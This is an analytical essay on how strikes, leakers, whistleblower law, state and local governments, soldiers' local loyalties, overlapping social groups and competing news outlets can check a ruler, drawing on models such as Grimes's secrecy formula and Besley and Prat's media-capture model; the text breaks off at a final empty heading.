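Refusing to work puts pressure on a ruler only if the ruler needs that work. Kapp needed trains, telephones and electricity within days, but a ruler funded by foreign aid or oil exports could wait out a teachers' strike for months. Workers in a few places, such as ports or power stations, may then matter more than a far larger number elsewhere.

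A strike also works only if the ruler cannot replace the strikers quickly. In August 1981 about 13,000 American air traffic controllers went on strike illegally for better pay and shorter hours. President Reagan dismissed more than 11,000 of them, and the government kept many flights going with supervisors, military controllers and staff who had not joined the strike. The controllers were not resisting an abuse of power, but their defeat shows that even highly skilled workers can lose if a government has prepared substitutes. A ruler can also replace people with machines, including AI systems.

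By 1933 German unions were much weaker than in 1920. About six million people were out of work, so employers could easily have replaced many strikers. The labour movement had also split, with Social Democrats and Communists now bitter enemies. Schneider thinks a repeat of the 1920 strike had become unrealistic, and the unions gave in to Hitler without a fight. Officials had also lost their reason for refusing to cooperate. As Brecht notes, Kapp had acted against the constitutional president, whereas in 1933 the president himself appointed Hitler chancellor. Two checks that had held in 1920 therefore both failed in 1933. The Depression probably contributed to both failures, because it weakened the unions and also won Hitler the votes that made his appointment possible.

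Finally, the ruler must be unable to watch everyone. In a threshold model, a ruler can prevent mass refusal by finding the few people who would refuse first, without arresting thousands. Surveillance makes those few easier to find. East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, had about 90,000 staff and well over 150,000 informers in a country of 16 million. For decades their surveillance kept most opposition small. But on 9 October 1989 some 70,000 people marched through Leipzig, far more than the police could arrest, and the security forces let them pass.

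## Insiders who know and can leak

One person can end a secret by talking, whereas a general strike needs thousands of people. Army officers suppressed Hugh Thompson's accusation about My Lai for about a year. Ronald Ridenhour, a soldier who had not been there, heard about the massacre from men who had, and in March 1969 he wrote to about thirty politicians and officials in Washington. The Army opened an investigation, and by the end of the year newspapers had reported the massacre.

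An abuse is hard to conceal because the people who carry it out learn something about it. Suppose a president holds forty critics in a secret prison. The guards see their faces, the cook knows how many meals to make, a clerk pays for the bus, and a doctor treats the injuries. Perhaps none of them knows who gave the order. But if any of them talks to a reporter, the reporter will know where to look for the rest.

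### How long a secret lasts

A simple model of this comes from Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*. Grimes wanted to show that popular conspiracy theories, such as a faked moon landing, involve too many people to stay secret, but the model applies equally to a real abuse. Suppose N people know the secret, and each has a probability p of disclosing it in a given year, deliberately or by accident. The chance of at least one disclosure in a year is then

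φ = 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ.

Grimes treats φ as a constant rate of exposure and assumes that one disclosure is enough. The chance that the secret is out within t years is

L = 1 − exp(−φt).

To estimate p, Grimes took three secrets that insiders had exposed and assumed that, by the time each came out, the chance of exposure had reached at least one half. Edward Snowden, a contractor, revealed PRISM, an internet surveillance programme run by the National Security Agency (NSA). Peter Buxtun exposed the Tuskegee study, in which the US Public Health Service deceived Black men in Alabama about their syphilis and left them untreated. Frederic Whitehurst, an FBI scientist, exposed misleading forensic evidence from the bureau's laboratory.

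| Secret | People Grimes counted | Years until exposure | Disclosures per million people per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 30,000 | 6 | 4.1 |
| Tuskegee study | 6,700 | 25 | 4.2 |
| FBI laboratory | 500 | 6 | 245 |

At four disclosures per million insiders per year, a secret that 10,000 people know has a 32 percent chance of coming out within ten years. If only ten people know it, the chance is 0.04 percent. A ruler could let in about 1,250 people and keep the ten-year risk below 5 percent. Ross (2022), in *Can You Keep a Secret?*, points out that arguments of this kind cannot rule out small conspiracies. Leaks also offer little protection against a quick conspiracy. Even with 10,000 insiders, the chance of exposure in the first year is under 4 percent, so a ruler who needs secrecy only until an election will usually get it.

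The original equations were wrong when the number of insiders changed. One graph, which followed 5,000 insiders as they aged and died, showed the probability of exposure peaking at 38 percent after 29 years and then falling, even though a secret stays exposed once it is out. Grimes's *Correction* (2016) adds up the risk year by year, so the curves only rise. The results for a constant number of insiders did not change. Martin Robbins, writing in Little Atoms, agreed that the error hardly affected the conclusions, but thought the model added little to the common-sense view that large groups are bad at keeping secrets.

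A smaller remaining flaw is that φ can never exceed 1, so the formula gives at most a 63 percent chance of exposure in the first year, even if the whole country knows. This cap makes almost no difference for 10,000 insiders.

### Do insiders act independently, and does anyone believe them?

The estimate of p is much less reliable than the algebra. Hagen (2022), in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, objects that Grimes used only secrets that came out, which makes disclosure look more common than it is, and nobody can count the secrets that held. Hagen also objects that Grimes counted whole institutions, including all 30,000 NSA staff. Grimes did this deliberately to get a low figure, and it makes disclosure look less likely than it is. If only 300 people knew about PRISM, each was about a hundred times as likely to disclose it as the table suggests. Nobody knows how far the two biases cancel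 out, so the true figure could be very different from four in a million. Whatever the figure is, 10,000 insiders are far more likely to expose a secret than ten.

Hagen also objects to how Grimes dated the Tuskegee study. Grimes counted from 1947, when doctors began withholding penicillin, although they had been deceiving the men since 1932. Counting all forty years lowers the estimate to 2.6 disclosures per million. Even at Grimes's original rate, a secret shared by 6,700 people would last forty years about a third of the time, so Hagen goes too far in taking the Tuskegee study's long survival as proof that the analysis is invalid.

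A more serious problem is that insiders often don't decide independently whether to leak, because they share a loyalty, an enemy or a fear of the same prosecutor. Suppose that in nine agencies out of ten nobody would ever talk, and that in the tenth insiders disclose at a rate of 40 per million. The average is still four per million, but the chance that an agency with 10,000 insiders exposes its secret within ten years falls from 32 percent to just under 10 percent. A ruler who can make everyone in an agency equally loyal or equally frightened gets much of the benefit of having fewer insiders.

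One disclosure is also not always enough. Mark Klein, a technician at the telephone company AT&T, said in 2006 that the company was giving the NSA access to vast amounts of data. Two NSA employees, Thomas Drake and William Binney, also raised the alarm. Hagen recounts that few people paid attention until Snowden produced documents in 2013. Buxtun also tried repeatedly before he succeeded, and a group of Black professionals who sent an editorial about Tuskegee to the *New York Times* and the *Washington Post* got no response. Because Grimes measured the time until a disclosure that worked, his p is better understood as the rate of successful disclosures, and people may talk far more often than that.

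### The Pentagon Papers

In 1967 Robert McNamara, the US defence secretary, commissioned a secret history of American policy in Vietnam. *The Pentagon Papers in the Federal Courts* (Kobrick, 2019) reports that the Defense Department made only fifteen copies of the 47-volume history. The history showed, among other things, that President Johnson had decided in April 1965 to use ground troops offensively and had concealed the change from the public.

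Daniel Ellsberg, who had written part of the study, read all of it in 1969 while working at the RAND Corporation, a think tank close to the Pentagon. He had turned against the war, and he photocopied the study with Anthony Russo's help. At first he wanted Congress to release it. As Ellsberg recounts in *Daniel Ellsberg’s Relations with Neil Sheehan, as Told in “Secrets”*, an extract from his memoir, Senator William Fulbright had a complete set but did not make it public. Senator George McGovern agreed to use the study, then changed his mind because he was running for president. Senator Charles Mathias, a Republican critic of the war, turned it down because it was about Democrats and asked for something on President Nixon instead. Ellsberg gave him some documents, but two months later Mathias's staff were still discussing strategy.

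In March 1971 Ellsberg approached Neil Sheehan, a reporter at the *New York Times*. He let Sheehan read the study and take notes but not copy it, because he feared that someone at the newspaper would alert the FBI before the editors had decided to publish. The FBI had received a report a year earlier that Ellsberg had copied the study. Ellsberg and his wife had more copies made at all-night shops and hid them with relatives and friends. The Intercept (2023) reports that Sheehan secretly made his own copy and told Ellsberg that the *Times* was still undecided, even as he and other reporters drafted the articles. Ellsberg learned the truth from someone else at the paper the day before the first article appeared.

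The *Times* began publishing on 13 June 1971. Two days later, at the government's request, Judge Murray Gurfein temporarily stopped the series. But the *Washington Post* had also obtained a copy and began its own series on 18 June. Judge Gerhard Gesell refused to stop the *Post* even temporarily, but an appeals court overruled him. After hearing the government's witnesses, both judges decided that the government had not proved serious harm to national security. The Supreme Court ruled six to three for the newspapers on 30 June. A ban on two newspapers might have achieved little, since Ellsberg and Russo's copy reached more than a dozen other outlets, according to the National Archives.

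The government charged Ellsberg with theft and espionage. During his trial in 1973, prosecutors disclosed that a White House unit known as the Plumbers had broken into his psychiatrist's office. A newspaper revealed that Nixon's aide John Ehrlichman had met the judge, Matthew Byrne, to discuss making him director of the FBI. Byrne nevertheless dismissed the charges after further evidence of illegal surveillance emerged. By then, two of the Plumbers had organised the burglary of the Democratic Party's offices in the Watergate building, and Nixon's attempt to cover up the White House's role led to his resignation in 1974.

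Ellsberg needed Russo's help, editors willing to publish and judges willing to let them continue. After each senator failed him, he could still turn to the *Times*. The senators' reasons did not apply to the paper because it had no presidential campaign or party to protect. Even so, the public learned of Johnson's decision six years late, and American troops remained in Vietnam until 1973.

### How rulers keep insiders quiet

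A ruler can divide a secret into compartments, so that each person knows only what the job requires. If only 100 of 10,000 staff understand what they are working on, the chance of exposure within ten years falls from 32 percent to 0.4 percent, according to Grimes's formula. Compartments also make a disclosure easier to deny. Klein had seen the equipment at AT&T but not what the NSA did with the data. However, someone usually has to combine the parts. McNamara's historians combined records from the Defense Department, the State Department and the CIA, so anyone who copied their study had all three. Snowden helped run the NSA's computer systems, which gave him access to far more than most of its analysts could see.

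Classification makes many disclosures a crime and lets officials claim dangers that outsiders cannot easily assess. In 1971 the government gave the courts a sealed list of secrets in the Pentagon Papers whose publication it said would cause harm. The National Security Archive (2011), a research group that collects declassified documents, compared these claims with the history of the war and found them very weak, even by the government's own arguments.

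Another way to find a leaker is to investigate the reporter. In January 2026 the FBI searched a *Washington Post* reporter's home and seized her devices (Richer and Tucker 2026, *Justice Department withdraws subpoenas that sought reporters' grand jury testimony, sources say*). The Justice Department later issued and withdrew subpoenas to reporters at the *Post* and the *Wall Street Journal*. In July it withdrew three more, which had sought the sources of *New York Times* articles about a presidential jet given by Qatar, after admitting legal errors (Sisak, Tucker and Neumeister 2026, *Government withdraws subpoenas of 3 reporters for The New York Times*). In November, judges stopped the department from searching journalists' records in a leak investigation (Tameez 2026, *A federal appeals court blocks the DOJ from searching journalists’ records*). The withdrawals and the ruling protected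 reporters, but an official who has read about the seized devices may still decide to say nothing.

Retaliation usually falls on the insider. Whitehurst wrote hundreds of letters to his superiors before he went to the Justice Department, and by Hagen's account he then lost his job and waited ten years for vindication. Drake went to Congress before he spoke to a reporter, and the government prosecuted him, though he eventually pleaded guilty to only a misdemeanour. Such prosecutions have been rare in the United States, so the fear of losing a career probably silences more people than the fear of prison. In a 2010 survey by the Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears federal employees' appeals, about a third of those who thought they had been identified as reporting wrongdoing said they had suffered reprisals or threats. Some may have blamed retaliation for unrelated setbacks, but the figure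 also leaves out everyone who kept quiet because they expected retaliation.

### Legal protection and its limits

American law forbids agencies from punishing most civil servants for reporting wrongdoing. An employee can complain to the Office of Special Counsel, which is separate from the employee's own agency. But the Congressional Research Service's *Schedule Policy/Career* (2026) notes that the law does not cover confidential and policy-making positions.

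The second Trump administration has moved more people into that exception. In February 2026 the Office of Personnel Management (OPM) issued a rule creating Schedule Policy/Career, a class of career jobs whose holders cannot appeal a dismissal. An executive order later placed about 8,000 jobs in it (Wagner, 2026, *More than 50 Dem lawmakers demand more Schedule F transparency*). These employees cannot take a retaliation claim to the Office of Special Counsel. OPM has instead made their own agencies responsible for enforcing the protections against retaliation.

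The government argues that managers find it too hard to remove people who perform badly or deliberately subvert a president's directives. The rule prohibits loyalty tests, and OPM's director, Scott Kupor, told Bloomberg Government that whistleblowers were still protected. The Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, objects that employees must now ask the agency they accuse to protect them. It adds that the older process was already slow and costly.

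POGO's objection is strong. Eight thousand jobs are a small share of the federal workforce, but the administration's definition includes people who work with unpublished policy proposals, who would be among the first to learn of a planned abuse. If an agency's head approves the abuse and also controls the complaints process, the safeguard is likely to fail along with the agency. Unions have challenged the change in court. The administration is also considering much wider use of non-disclosure agreements, and *Bill would let federal whistleblowers sue if disciplined over violating NDAs* (Wagner, 2026) describes a Democratic proposal to protect employees who break them to report wrongdoing.

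### The case against leaks

Insiders can expose legitimate secrets as easily as abuses. In 1971 the government argued that publishing the Pentagon Papers could obstruct talks on ending the war and freeing prisoners. Ellsberg had kept the volumes on peace negotiations from the *Times*, but a government cannot rely on every leaker to be so careful. The three dissenting justices complained that the courts had only days to examine papers the *Times* had held for three months. Even Justice William Brennan, who voted with the newspapers, would have let courts block publication if it would immediately cause harm comparable to endangering a troopship at sea.

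Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, defended the 2026 investigations by arguing that people entrusted with the nation's secrets should not share them with reporters. He has a point, because a leaker is usually an unelected official who decides alone that the public's interest outweighs the danger, and who may have seen only part of the secret.

Factions also use leaks against their rivals. Mathias wanted documents that would hurt Nixon, while Nixon's first thought about the Pentagon Papers was that they might damage the Democrats. Officials who leak to defeat a rival have no reason to reveal their own side's abuses, and they may leave out whatever weakens their case. The documents can still be genuine. If rival factions know one another's secrets, each has a reason to expose the other, but the public is much worse off when only one faction has access to the files.

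### When insiders can expose an abuse

Spreading knowledge among many people helps expose wrongdoing only if some of them have motives the ruler does not control. Ellsberg had come to think the war was wrong, and Whitehurst objected to bad science. If a ruler picks every insider for loyalty, thousands may know about wrongdoing without any of them being willing to reveal it. If AI systems did most of the work, there might be few human insiders left, and exposure could depend on whether the systems were able to report wrongdoing.

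Insiders also need someone outside to tell who doesn't share their superiors' reasons for ignoring them. Buxtun complained about the Tuskegee study within the Public Health Service for years, but the study continued. In July 1972 the Associated Press published what he had told its reporters, and the government ended the study later that year.

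## Local loyalties and overlapping social groups

An insider who finds nobody in the capital willing to act may still find someone in a state or city government. Governors, mayors and sheriffs do not usually owe their jobs to the national ruler. In the United States, local voters elect them, and a president can neither dismiss nor promote them. State and local taxes pay for most of what they do, and they have their own police. The national government also needs their help, since state and local agencies employ several times as many police officers as it does. These officials can often refuse to help with something they think is wrong, leaving federal agents to do it alone.

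### Why a president cannot give orders to a sheriff

In 1993 Congress passed the Brady Act, which required local police chiefs and sheriffs to check the backgrounds of people buying handguns until a federal system was ready. Two sheriffs, Jay Printz of Montana and Richard Mack of Arizona, sued. In *Printz v. United States* (1997), the Supreme Court ruled five to four that Congress cannot order state or local officers to carry out a federal programme. It had already ruled in 1992 that Congress cannot order a state to pass a law. Lawyers call this the anti-commandeering rule. Justice Antonin Scalia wrote for the majority that the federal government's power would grow immeasurably if it could force the police of all fifty states to work for it at no cost.

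The rule lets a state decline to help federal agents, but not obstruct them. Agents can still make arrests in a city whose police won't assist them, and a mayor who hid a suspect could go to prison. Congress can also attach conditions to grants, within limits. The rule mostly makes federal policy more expensive, because the government has to hire and pay its own people. Justice John Paul Stevens, dissenting, thought this would backfire by giving Washington a reason to build vast bureaucracies of its own. He had a point, since in 2025 Congress gave Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) about $75 billion in extra funds, partly to hire thousands more officers.

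States can also resist from inside a federal programme, as the law professors Jessica Bulman-Pozen and Heather Gerken described in "Uncooperative Federalism" (2009). States run much of federal welfare, health and environmental policy. They employ the staff and know the details, and Washington would struggle to replace them, so they can bend a policy or refuse to carry out parts of it. The paper added to the usual scholarly picture of a defiant state as a rival government with powers of its own. Its argument resembles the consent theory of power, with state governments in place of workers. It is also in tension with *Printz*, because a sheriff with no part in a background check programme has much less to withhold than one who has to run the checks and can do so slowly or badly.

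### The fight over voter lists

American states run elections, including those for Congress and the presidency. But President Trump has claimed that in federal elections they are "merely an 'agent' for the Federal Government", as quoted in a report by the State Democracy Research Initiative (2026). Since May 2025 the Justice Department has asked at least 48 states for their complete voter registration lists, including driver's licence numbers and partial Social Security numbers.

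The department bases its case on three laws. Two, from 1993 and 2002, require states to keep accurate voter lists, and the attorney general enforces both. The third, the Civil Rights Act of 1960, lets the attorney general demand election records. In a statement from the Justice Department (2025), Harmeet Dhillon, who heads its Civil Rights Division, argued that the department needed the lists to protect citizens from "vote dilution", in which an unlawful vote offsets a lawful one. The Constitution lets Congress override state rules for congressional elections, so the anti-commandeering rule protects states less here than it does on immigration. The disputes were mainly about the wording of the three laws.

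The Justice Department sued 30 states and the District of Columbia, and it has not won a case. The Brennan Center's *Tracker of Justice Department Requests for Voter Information* (2025), as updated on 10 November 2026, counts 28 dismissals. Oklahoma settled by agreeing to hand over its voter list. In the remaining two cases, against Hawaii and Idaho, judges had put proceedings on hold until an appeals court ruled on the California and Oregon cases.

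ProPublica's *How Judges Eviscerated Trump's DOJ Voter Data Lawsuits* (2026) examines the first 26 final rulings. Seven of the suits relied mainly on the two list-keeping laws, and judges held that those laws gave the department no right to the lists. The other 19 relied on the 1960 Act, which judges held covered registration documents but not lists that states compile themselves. They also held that the department had not properly explained why it wanted the lists.

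Trump appointed eight of the 26 judges, George W. Bush four and Democratic presidents 14. In Klerman's immigration cases, Trump's lower-court appointees had voted for the government 58 percent of the time. If these eight had been as favourable to the government and had decided independently, the chance of all eight ruling against the department would have been about one in a thousand. Most likely, the department's arguments were so weak that almost no judge would have accepted them. In Eckhardt and Lee's terms this was an easy case, so it provides little evidence of how the same judges would fail on a hard one.

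On 9 October 2026 a federal judge, Sparkle Sooknanan, struck down the policy behind the Justice Department's requests for state voter rolls. Rivas (2026), in *Federal judge shuts down Trump DOJ's nationwide voter roll crusade*, reports that the ruling also barred the department from using lists that states had volunteered under the programme. Participating states had agreed to remove, within 45 days, any voters the department flagged as ineligible, and Sooknanan found that the policy had already removed US citizens from the rolls. Her ruling therefore also protected voters in states whose officials had complied.

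The government has had some success too. CBS News' *Supreme Court allows Trump administration to use SAVE database* (2026) reports that in September the Supreme Court voted six to three to let the government, for now, review voter rolls using SAVE, a federal database for checking citizenship. States can still use SAVE themselves. But Gooding's *Supreme Court rejects Trump's demand to set aside California ballots* (2026) reports that on the eve of the November elections the court refused to make California set aside about 20,000 postal ballots from people the government argued might not be citizens. The department has also appealed most of its defeats. State Democracy Research Initiative's *Tracker* (2026) records that by mid-October it had lost the only appeal decided, over Michigan, although some judges wanted to rehear that case.

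Whether a state complied depended heavily on party. The Brennan Center lists at least 16 states that handed over complete lists, all of which Trump won in 2024. All 19 states that he lost that year refused, and the department sued every one. OPB's *The Justice Department has now sued 18 states* (2025) noted that the first suits were mostly against Democratic-led states. Later suits were also brought against several states with Republican governors, including Georgia, Idaho, Utah and West Virginia. Mississippi, South Dakota and Tennessee supplied their lists but would not sign the agreement that came with the request. The fifty state governments therefore provide far fewer than fifty independent checks, though more than two.

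### The Minnesota subpoenas

The anti-commandeering rule mattered more directly in Minnesota. Early in 2026, during a large immigration operation in Minneapolis, federal prosecutors issued grand jury subpoenas to Governor Tim Walz, Attorney General Keith Ellison, Minneapolis Mayor Jacob Frey and others. The prosecutors wanted records on how far the state had cooperated with immigration enforcement. The Justice Department was reportedly investigating whether officials had conspired to impede federal agents. Such a conspiracy would be a crime, and the rule does not protect officials from prosecution for it.

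On 17 June Chief Judge Patrick Schiltz, a Bush appointee, quashed six of the subpoenas. Courts presume that a grand jury subpoena is reasonable, so the standard for quashing one is demanding. Just Security's *Zero Evidence* quotes his finding that any connection between the records and a possible crime ranged "from extremely weak to nonexistent". He relied partly on public statements by Trump and senior officials. According to Thompson (2026), in *Judge quashes federal subpoenas targeting Walz, Ellison, other MN leaders*, he concluded that the department was trying to harass the state's leaders into enforcing immigration policy. The federal government could not order them to do that, so it could not use a criminal investigation to force them either.

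In both disputes, state officials held out partly because federal judges agreed with them. If the judges had ordered Maine or Minnesota to comply, anyone who still refused would have risked a fine or jail for contempt. So state governments and federal courts are less independent of each other than their separate elections and appointments suggest.

A central government may also have a lawful way to take over a regional one. Prussia contained about three fifths of Germany's people and had its own large police force, under a government led by Social Democrats. In July 1932 the chancellor, Franz von Papen, removed that government with an emergency decree signed by President Hindenburg, and its ministers left without a fight. When Hitler became chancellor six months later, Hermann Göring took charge of the Prussian police and enrolled tens of thousands of stormtroopers and other nationalists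 as auxiliaries.

### When local officials are the abusers

The 1960 law that the Justice Department used against the states dates from a time when the worst abuses were local. Officials in the South had kept Black citizens off the voter rolls for decades, then destroyed or withheld the records that would have proved it. Judge Randolph Moss, quoted by ProPublica, described the law as the department's response to two years of such obstruction.

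Southern officials resisted school desegregation in the same way. The Supreme Court held segregated public schools unconstitutional in *Brown v. Board of Education* in 1954. Three years later, Governor Orval Faubus of Arkansas ordered the state's National Guard to keep nine Black students out of Central High School in Little Rock. President Eisenhower took command of the Guard and sent paratroopers to escort the students. Prince Edward County in Virginia closed its public schools for five years rather than integrate them. Gerald Rosenberg calculates in *The Hollow Hope* (1991) that ten years after *Brown* only about 1 percent of Black children in the former Confederate states went to school with white children.

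Faubus had his own electorate, budget and armed force, which are what a governor needs to stand up to a president. Because Southern states stopped many Black citizens from voting, his electorate was mostly white, and the people he was harming could not remove him. Although local independence makes it harder for one ruler to abuse everyone, it also helps a local majority abuse its neighbours. The political scientist William Riker was right that it has no built-in tendency to protect the weak, but his 1964 conclusion that an American who disapproved of racism should disapprove of federalism was too sweeping. Before the Civil War, several Northern states had used the same independence to keep their officers and jails from helping slave owners recover people who had escaped.

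Resistance in the South ended only under outside pressure. In 1964 Congress made federal school money conditional on desegregation, and courts issued much stricter orders. By 1973 about nine in ten Black children in the region attended school with white children. National and local officials can check each other because different people choose them.

### Soldiers and the people in front of them

Soldiers have local ties too, and may hesitate to fire on a crowd that could include their relatives or former classmates, or that speaks with their accent. In March 1871 troops in Paris refused to fire on a crowd trying to stop them from removing cannon from Montmartre, and some joined it. The French government withdrew to Versailles and rebuilt its army with men from the provinces and returning prisoners of war. In May that army retook the city and killed thousands of Parisians.

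China's leaders faced a similar difficulty in 1989, when protesters occupied Tiananmen Square. They declared martial law on 20 May, but residents of Beijing surrounded the army's trucks, brought the soldiers food and argued with them, and after a few days the troops pulled back. Major General Xu Qinxian, who commanded the 38th Group Army at nearby Baoding, had already refused to lead his men into the city, and a court martial later sent him to prison. The leaders then assembled perhaps 200,000 troops from many parts of the country. On the night of 3 June these troops shot their way to the square, killing at least several hundred people.

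Wu Renhua, a former protester who spent years identifying the units involved, concluded that the local 38th Army did much of the shooting, under a new commander. Many early accounts had blamed the 27th, an army from further away. Wu's conclusion fits poorly with the theory, which would predict that outsiders did the killing while local troops held back. Bringing in other units may still have mattered indirectly, because once so many troops were on their way, the men of the 38th had little reason to think that their own refusal would save anyone.

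Little Rock is also hard for the theory to explain. Arkansas guardsmen kept the nine students out under Faubus, then guardsmen from the same state spent much of the school year protecting them under Eisenhower. Their home communities had not changed, but most of the guardsmen evidently thought the change of commander was reason enough to follow the new orders.

Rulers still act as though local ties matter. Mai Hassan's "The Strategic Shuffle" (2017) examines about 8,000 postings of local security officers in Kenya during the 1990s. President Daniel arap Moi's government sent officers from his own ethnic group to districts that could swing an election and kept officers from the opposition's groups away from them. The postings show how the government expected the officers to behave, but not whether they would have behaved that way. In the United States, President Trump sent about 200 Texas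 guardsmen to Illinois in October 2025 over the objections of its governor. Courts barred him from deploying them on the streets, and in December the Supreme Court declined to lift the ban.

### Divisions that cut across one another

A soldier from Beijing is also the son of a farmer or a professor, and may be a Party member or a Christian. The German sociologist Georg Simmel argued in 1908 that people in modern societies belong to many circles at once, such as a family, a trade and a church, and that each circle contains different people. Two people who are opponents in one circle are often allies in another.

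In *The Governmental Process* (1951), David Truman argued that overlapping membership restrains organised groups. A union that attacks the Catholic Church will lose some of its Catholic members, so its leaders have a reason to be careful. Seymour Martin Lipset, in *Political Man* (1960), thought democracy was more stable where people's politically important ties pulled them in different directions. Political scientists call social divisions that produce such ties cross-cutting cleavages. Cleavages reinforce one another when they line up, as when nearly all the poor belong to one religion, live in one region and vote for one party.

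Cross-cutting cleavages make it harder for a ruler to get every institution to give way, because every appeal turns away some of the people the ruler needs. An appeal to religion may please half the judges and half the railway workers but alienate the rest of both. An appeal to class then divides each group along a different line.

Joel Selway (2011) proposed a way to measure this in "The Measurement of Cross-cutting Cleavages and Other Multidimensional Cleavage Structures". His index is one minus the statistical association between two divisions:

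C = 1 − √(χ² / (n(k − 1))).

Here n is the number of people, and k is the number of groups in whichever division has fewer. χ² measures how far the actual numbers depart from those expected if the two divisions were unrelated. C is 1 if knowing a person's region does not help predict their religion, and 0 if it predicts their religion perfectly.

Suppose three countries each have 100 officials, half from the north and half from the south, half Catholic and half Protestant.

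| Country | Northern Catholics | Northern Protestants | Southern Catholics | Southern Protestants | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 1 |
| B | 40 | 10 | 10 | 40 | 0.4 |
| C | 50 | 0 | 0 | 50 | 0 |

If region and religion were unrelated, each combination would contain 25 people. In country B every combination is off by 15, so χ² = 4 × 15²/25 = 36. The association is √(36/100) = 0.6, and the index is 0.4.

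Suppose that the army's officers are Catholics and the judges are northerners, and that the ruler wins over every Catholic with an appeal to religion. He gains the whole army in all three countries, along with half the judges in country A, four fifths in country B and all of them in country C. In country C, one appeal has disabled both checks, even though their members seemed to come from different groups.

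The same formula can be applied to the dispute over voter lists. By the Brennan Center's count, 16 of the 31 states Trump won in 2024 handed over complete lists, and none of the 19 he lost did. The association between party and compliance is 0.54, so the index is 0.46, close to country B's.

Selway's index measures only how groups overlap, not which division people care about, and that can change quickly. In a war, officials who differ in region, religion and class may all respond to an appeal to the nation, as most American institutions did when the army removed Japanese Americans from the West Coast.

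Some evidence suggests that cross-cutting cleavages make politics safer. Gubler and Selway (2012) estimated that civil wars were on average nearly twelve times less likely to begin in countries where ethnicity cut across class, region and religion. Peace could be a cause of some of that mixing as well as a result, since decades of peace give groups time to mix. The Netherlands is a well-known exception to Lipset's claim. For much of the twentieth century, Dutch Catholics, Protestants and socialists had separate schools, unions, newspapers and parties, yet democracy was stable. Arend Lijphart credited their leaders' willingness to compromise. The separate unions and newspapers may even have served as checks, because a ruler would have had to win over each community's leaders in turn.

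Conflicting loyalties can also make people passive. Diana Mutz (2002) found that Americans who heard more political disagreement from people they knew were less likely to take part in politics. Officials with mixed loyalties might be slow to join an abuse and equally slow to resist one, which is a drawback when many people have to refuse together.

### An experiment in Mali

Countries differ in too many ways for comparisons between them to settle whether cross-cutting ties weaken an ethnic appeal. Thad Dunning and Lauren Harrison therefore ran an experiment in Mali, which they describe in "Cross-cutting Cleavages and Ethnic Voting" (2010). Mali has several large ethnic groups, but its politics had seldom divided along ethnic lines. Malians have a custom called cousinage, or joking kinship, which links families with certain surnames. A Keita, for instance, may tease a Coulibaly about his appetite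 and expect his help. Many of these cousins belong to different ethnic groups.

In Bamako, the capital, the researchers showed more than 800 people a video of a man giving a speech as a candidate for parliament. They kept the speech the same but varied the candidate's surname, from which a Malian can usually infer both ethnicity and cousinage. For some viewers, the surname made him a cousin from their own ethnic group, a cousin from another group, or a non-cousin from either group. Other viewers heard no surname or heard their own.

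On average, viewers preferred candidates from their own ethnic group, and they also preferred cousins. Cousinage roughly cancelled the disadvantage of being an outsider, so a cousin from another group did about as well as a non-cousin from the viewer's own. Because the researchers assigned surnames at random, differences between the viewers cannot easily explain the result.

However, people risk nothing by rating a stranger on a video, whereas an official who breaks with his own group may lose friends or a job. In the experiment, cousinage made an appeal to ethnicity less powerful but gave the candidate a second way to win people over. A ruler could use it the same way, so ties across groups protect institutions only if the ruler does not hold all of them.

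### Partisan sorting in the United States

American party loyalties used to cut across other divisions much more than they do now. The Democratic Party of the 1950s included Black workers in Chicago and white segregationists in Alabama, and both parties had liberals and conservatives. Lilliana Mason's *Uncivil Agreement* (2018) describes how party has since aligned with race, religion and ideology. The Pew Research Center found in 2014 that 92 percent of Republicans were more conservative than the median Democrat, up from 64 percent twenty years earlier. Mason argues that people whose identities all align with one party are angrier at the other side, even if their opinions on policy are moderate. A president can now reach churchgoers, conservatives and rural voters with one partisan appeal more easily than Eisenhower could have.

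Professions have political leanings. Pew found in 2024 that 63 percent of military veterans were Republicans or leaned that way, though veterans are only a rough guide to serving troops. In a 2022 survey by Lars Willnat, David Weaver and Cleveland Wilhoit, 36 percent of American journalists called themselves Democrats and 3.4 percent Republicans. This sorting makes members of each profession more likely to fail together as a check on power, but it also makes the army and the press differ from each other, so a president of either party would probably find one of them harder to win over. The danger is greatest if the army is the one that sympathizes with the president, because the press cannot physically stop soldiers.

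The civil service remains more politically mixed. Jörg Spenkuch, Edoardo Teso and Guo Xu (2023) matched federal personnel records from 1997 to 2019 with voter registrations. Political appointees changed with each president, but the party balance among career staff did not, so every president had to work with many people from the other party. Contracts overseen by officers from the opposing party had larger cost overruns and longer delays. A president may therefore have an ordinary managerial reason to replace opposing civil servants with supporters, and outsiders would find it hard to tell whether the motive was that or something worse.

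## Competing owners and reporters in the press

American journalists may mostly lean towards one party, but they work for companies that compete for the same audience. An editor who drops a story because it would embarrass the president has to consider that a rival may run it the next morning. A newspaper that publishes when its rivals have kept quiet gains readers. This competition gives the press a protection that courts and armies lack, since a judge, for example, gains nothing when other judges give way.

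Besley and Prat (2006) used this idea in *Handcuffs for the Grabbing Hand* to model media capture, by which they mean news organisations suppressing what they know in return for money or favours from the government.

### What it costs to silence every outlet

Suppose a ruler has done something that would lose him the next election, and n separately owned outlets have proof of it. The story can bring in extra income of a from readers and advertisers, split equally among the outlets that publish it. The ruler can secretly offer each outlet a payment to stay silent, and staying in office is worth r to him. One report is enough to inform every voter, so the payments are useless to him unless he buys every outlet's silence.

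If there are seven outlets, a story is worth $10 million and the office is worth $60 million to the ruler, he must offer each outlet $10 million to suppress the story. Each would earn only about $1.4 million if all seven published, but an outlet that expects the other six to stay silent can earn the whole $10 million by publishing alone. The bribes would total $70 million, more than the office is worth to him, so he pays nobody and the story comes out. With five outlets, he would pay $50 million and stay in power.

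Besley and Prat also include a transaction cost, τ, which is what the ruler must spend to give an owner one dollar's worth of benefit. The ruler can silence the press only if

n × τ × a ≤ r.

As a rough test, Besley and Prat compared 88 countries. Where the five largest newspapers held more than three quarters of the market, the president or prime minister had been in office for 10.8 years on average, compared with 5.3 years elsewhere. Corruption was also worse where ownership was concentrated. Besley and Prat warn against inferring causation from these figures. It could easily run the other way, since a ruler who stays in office for a decade has time to help friends buy newspapers.

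### How a ruler can pay less

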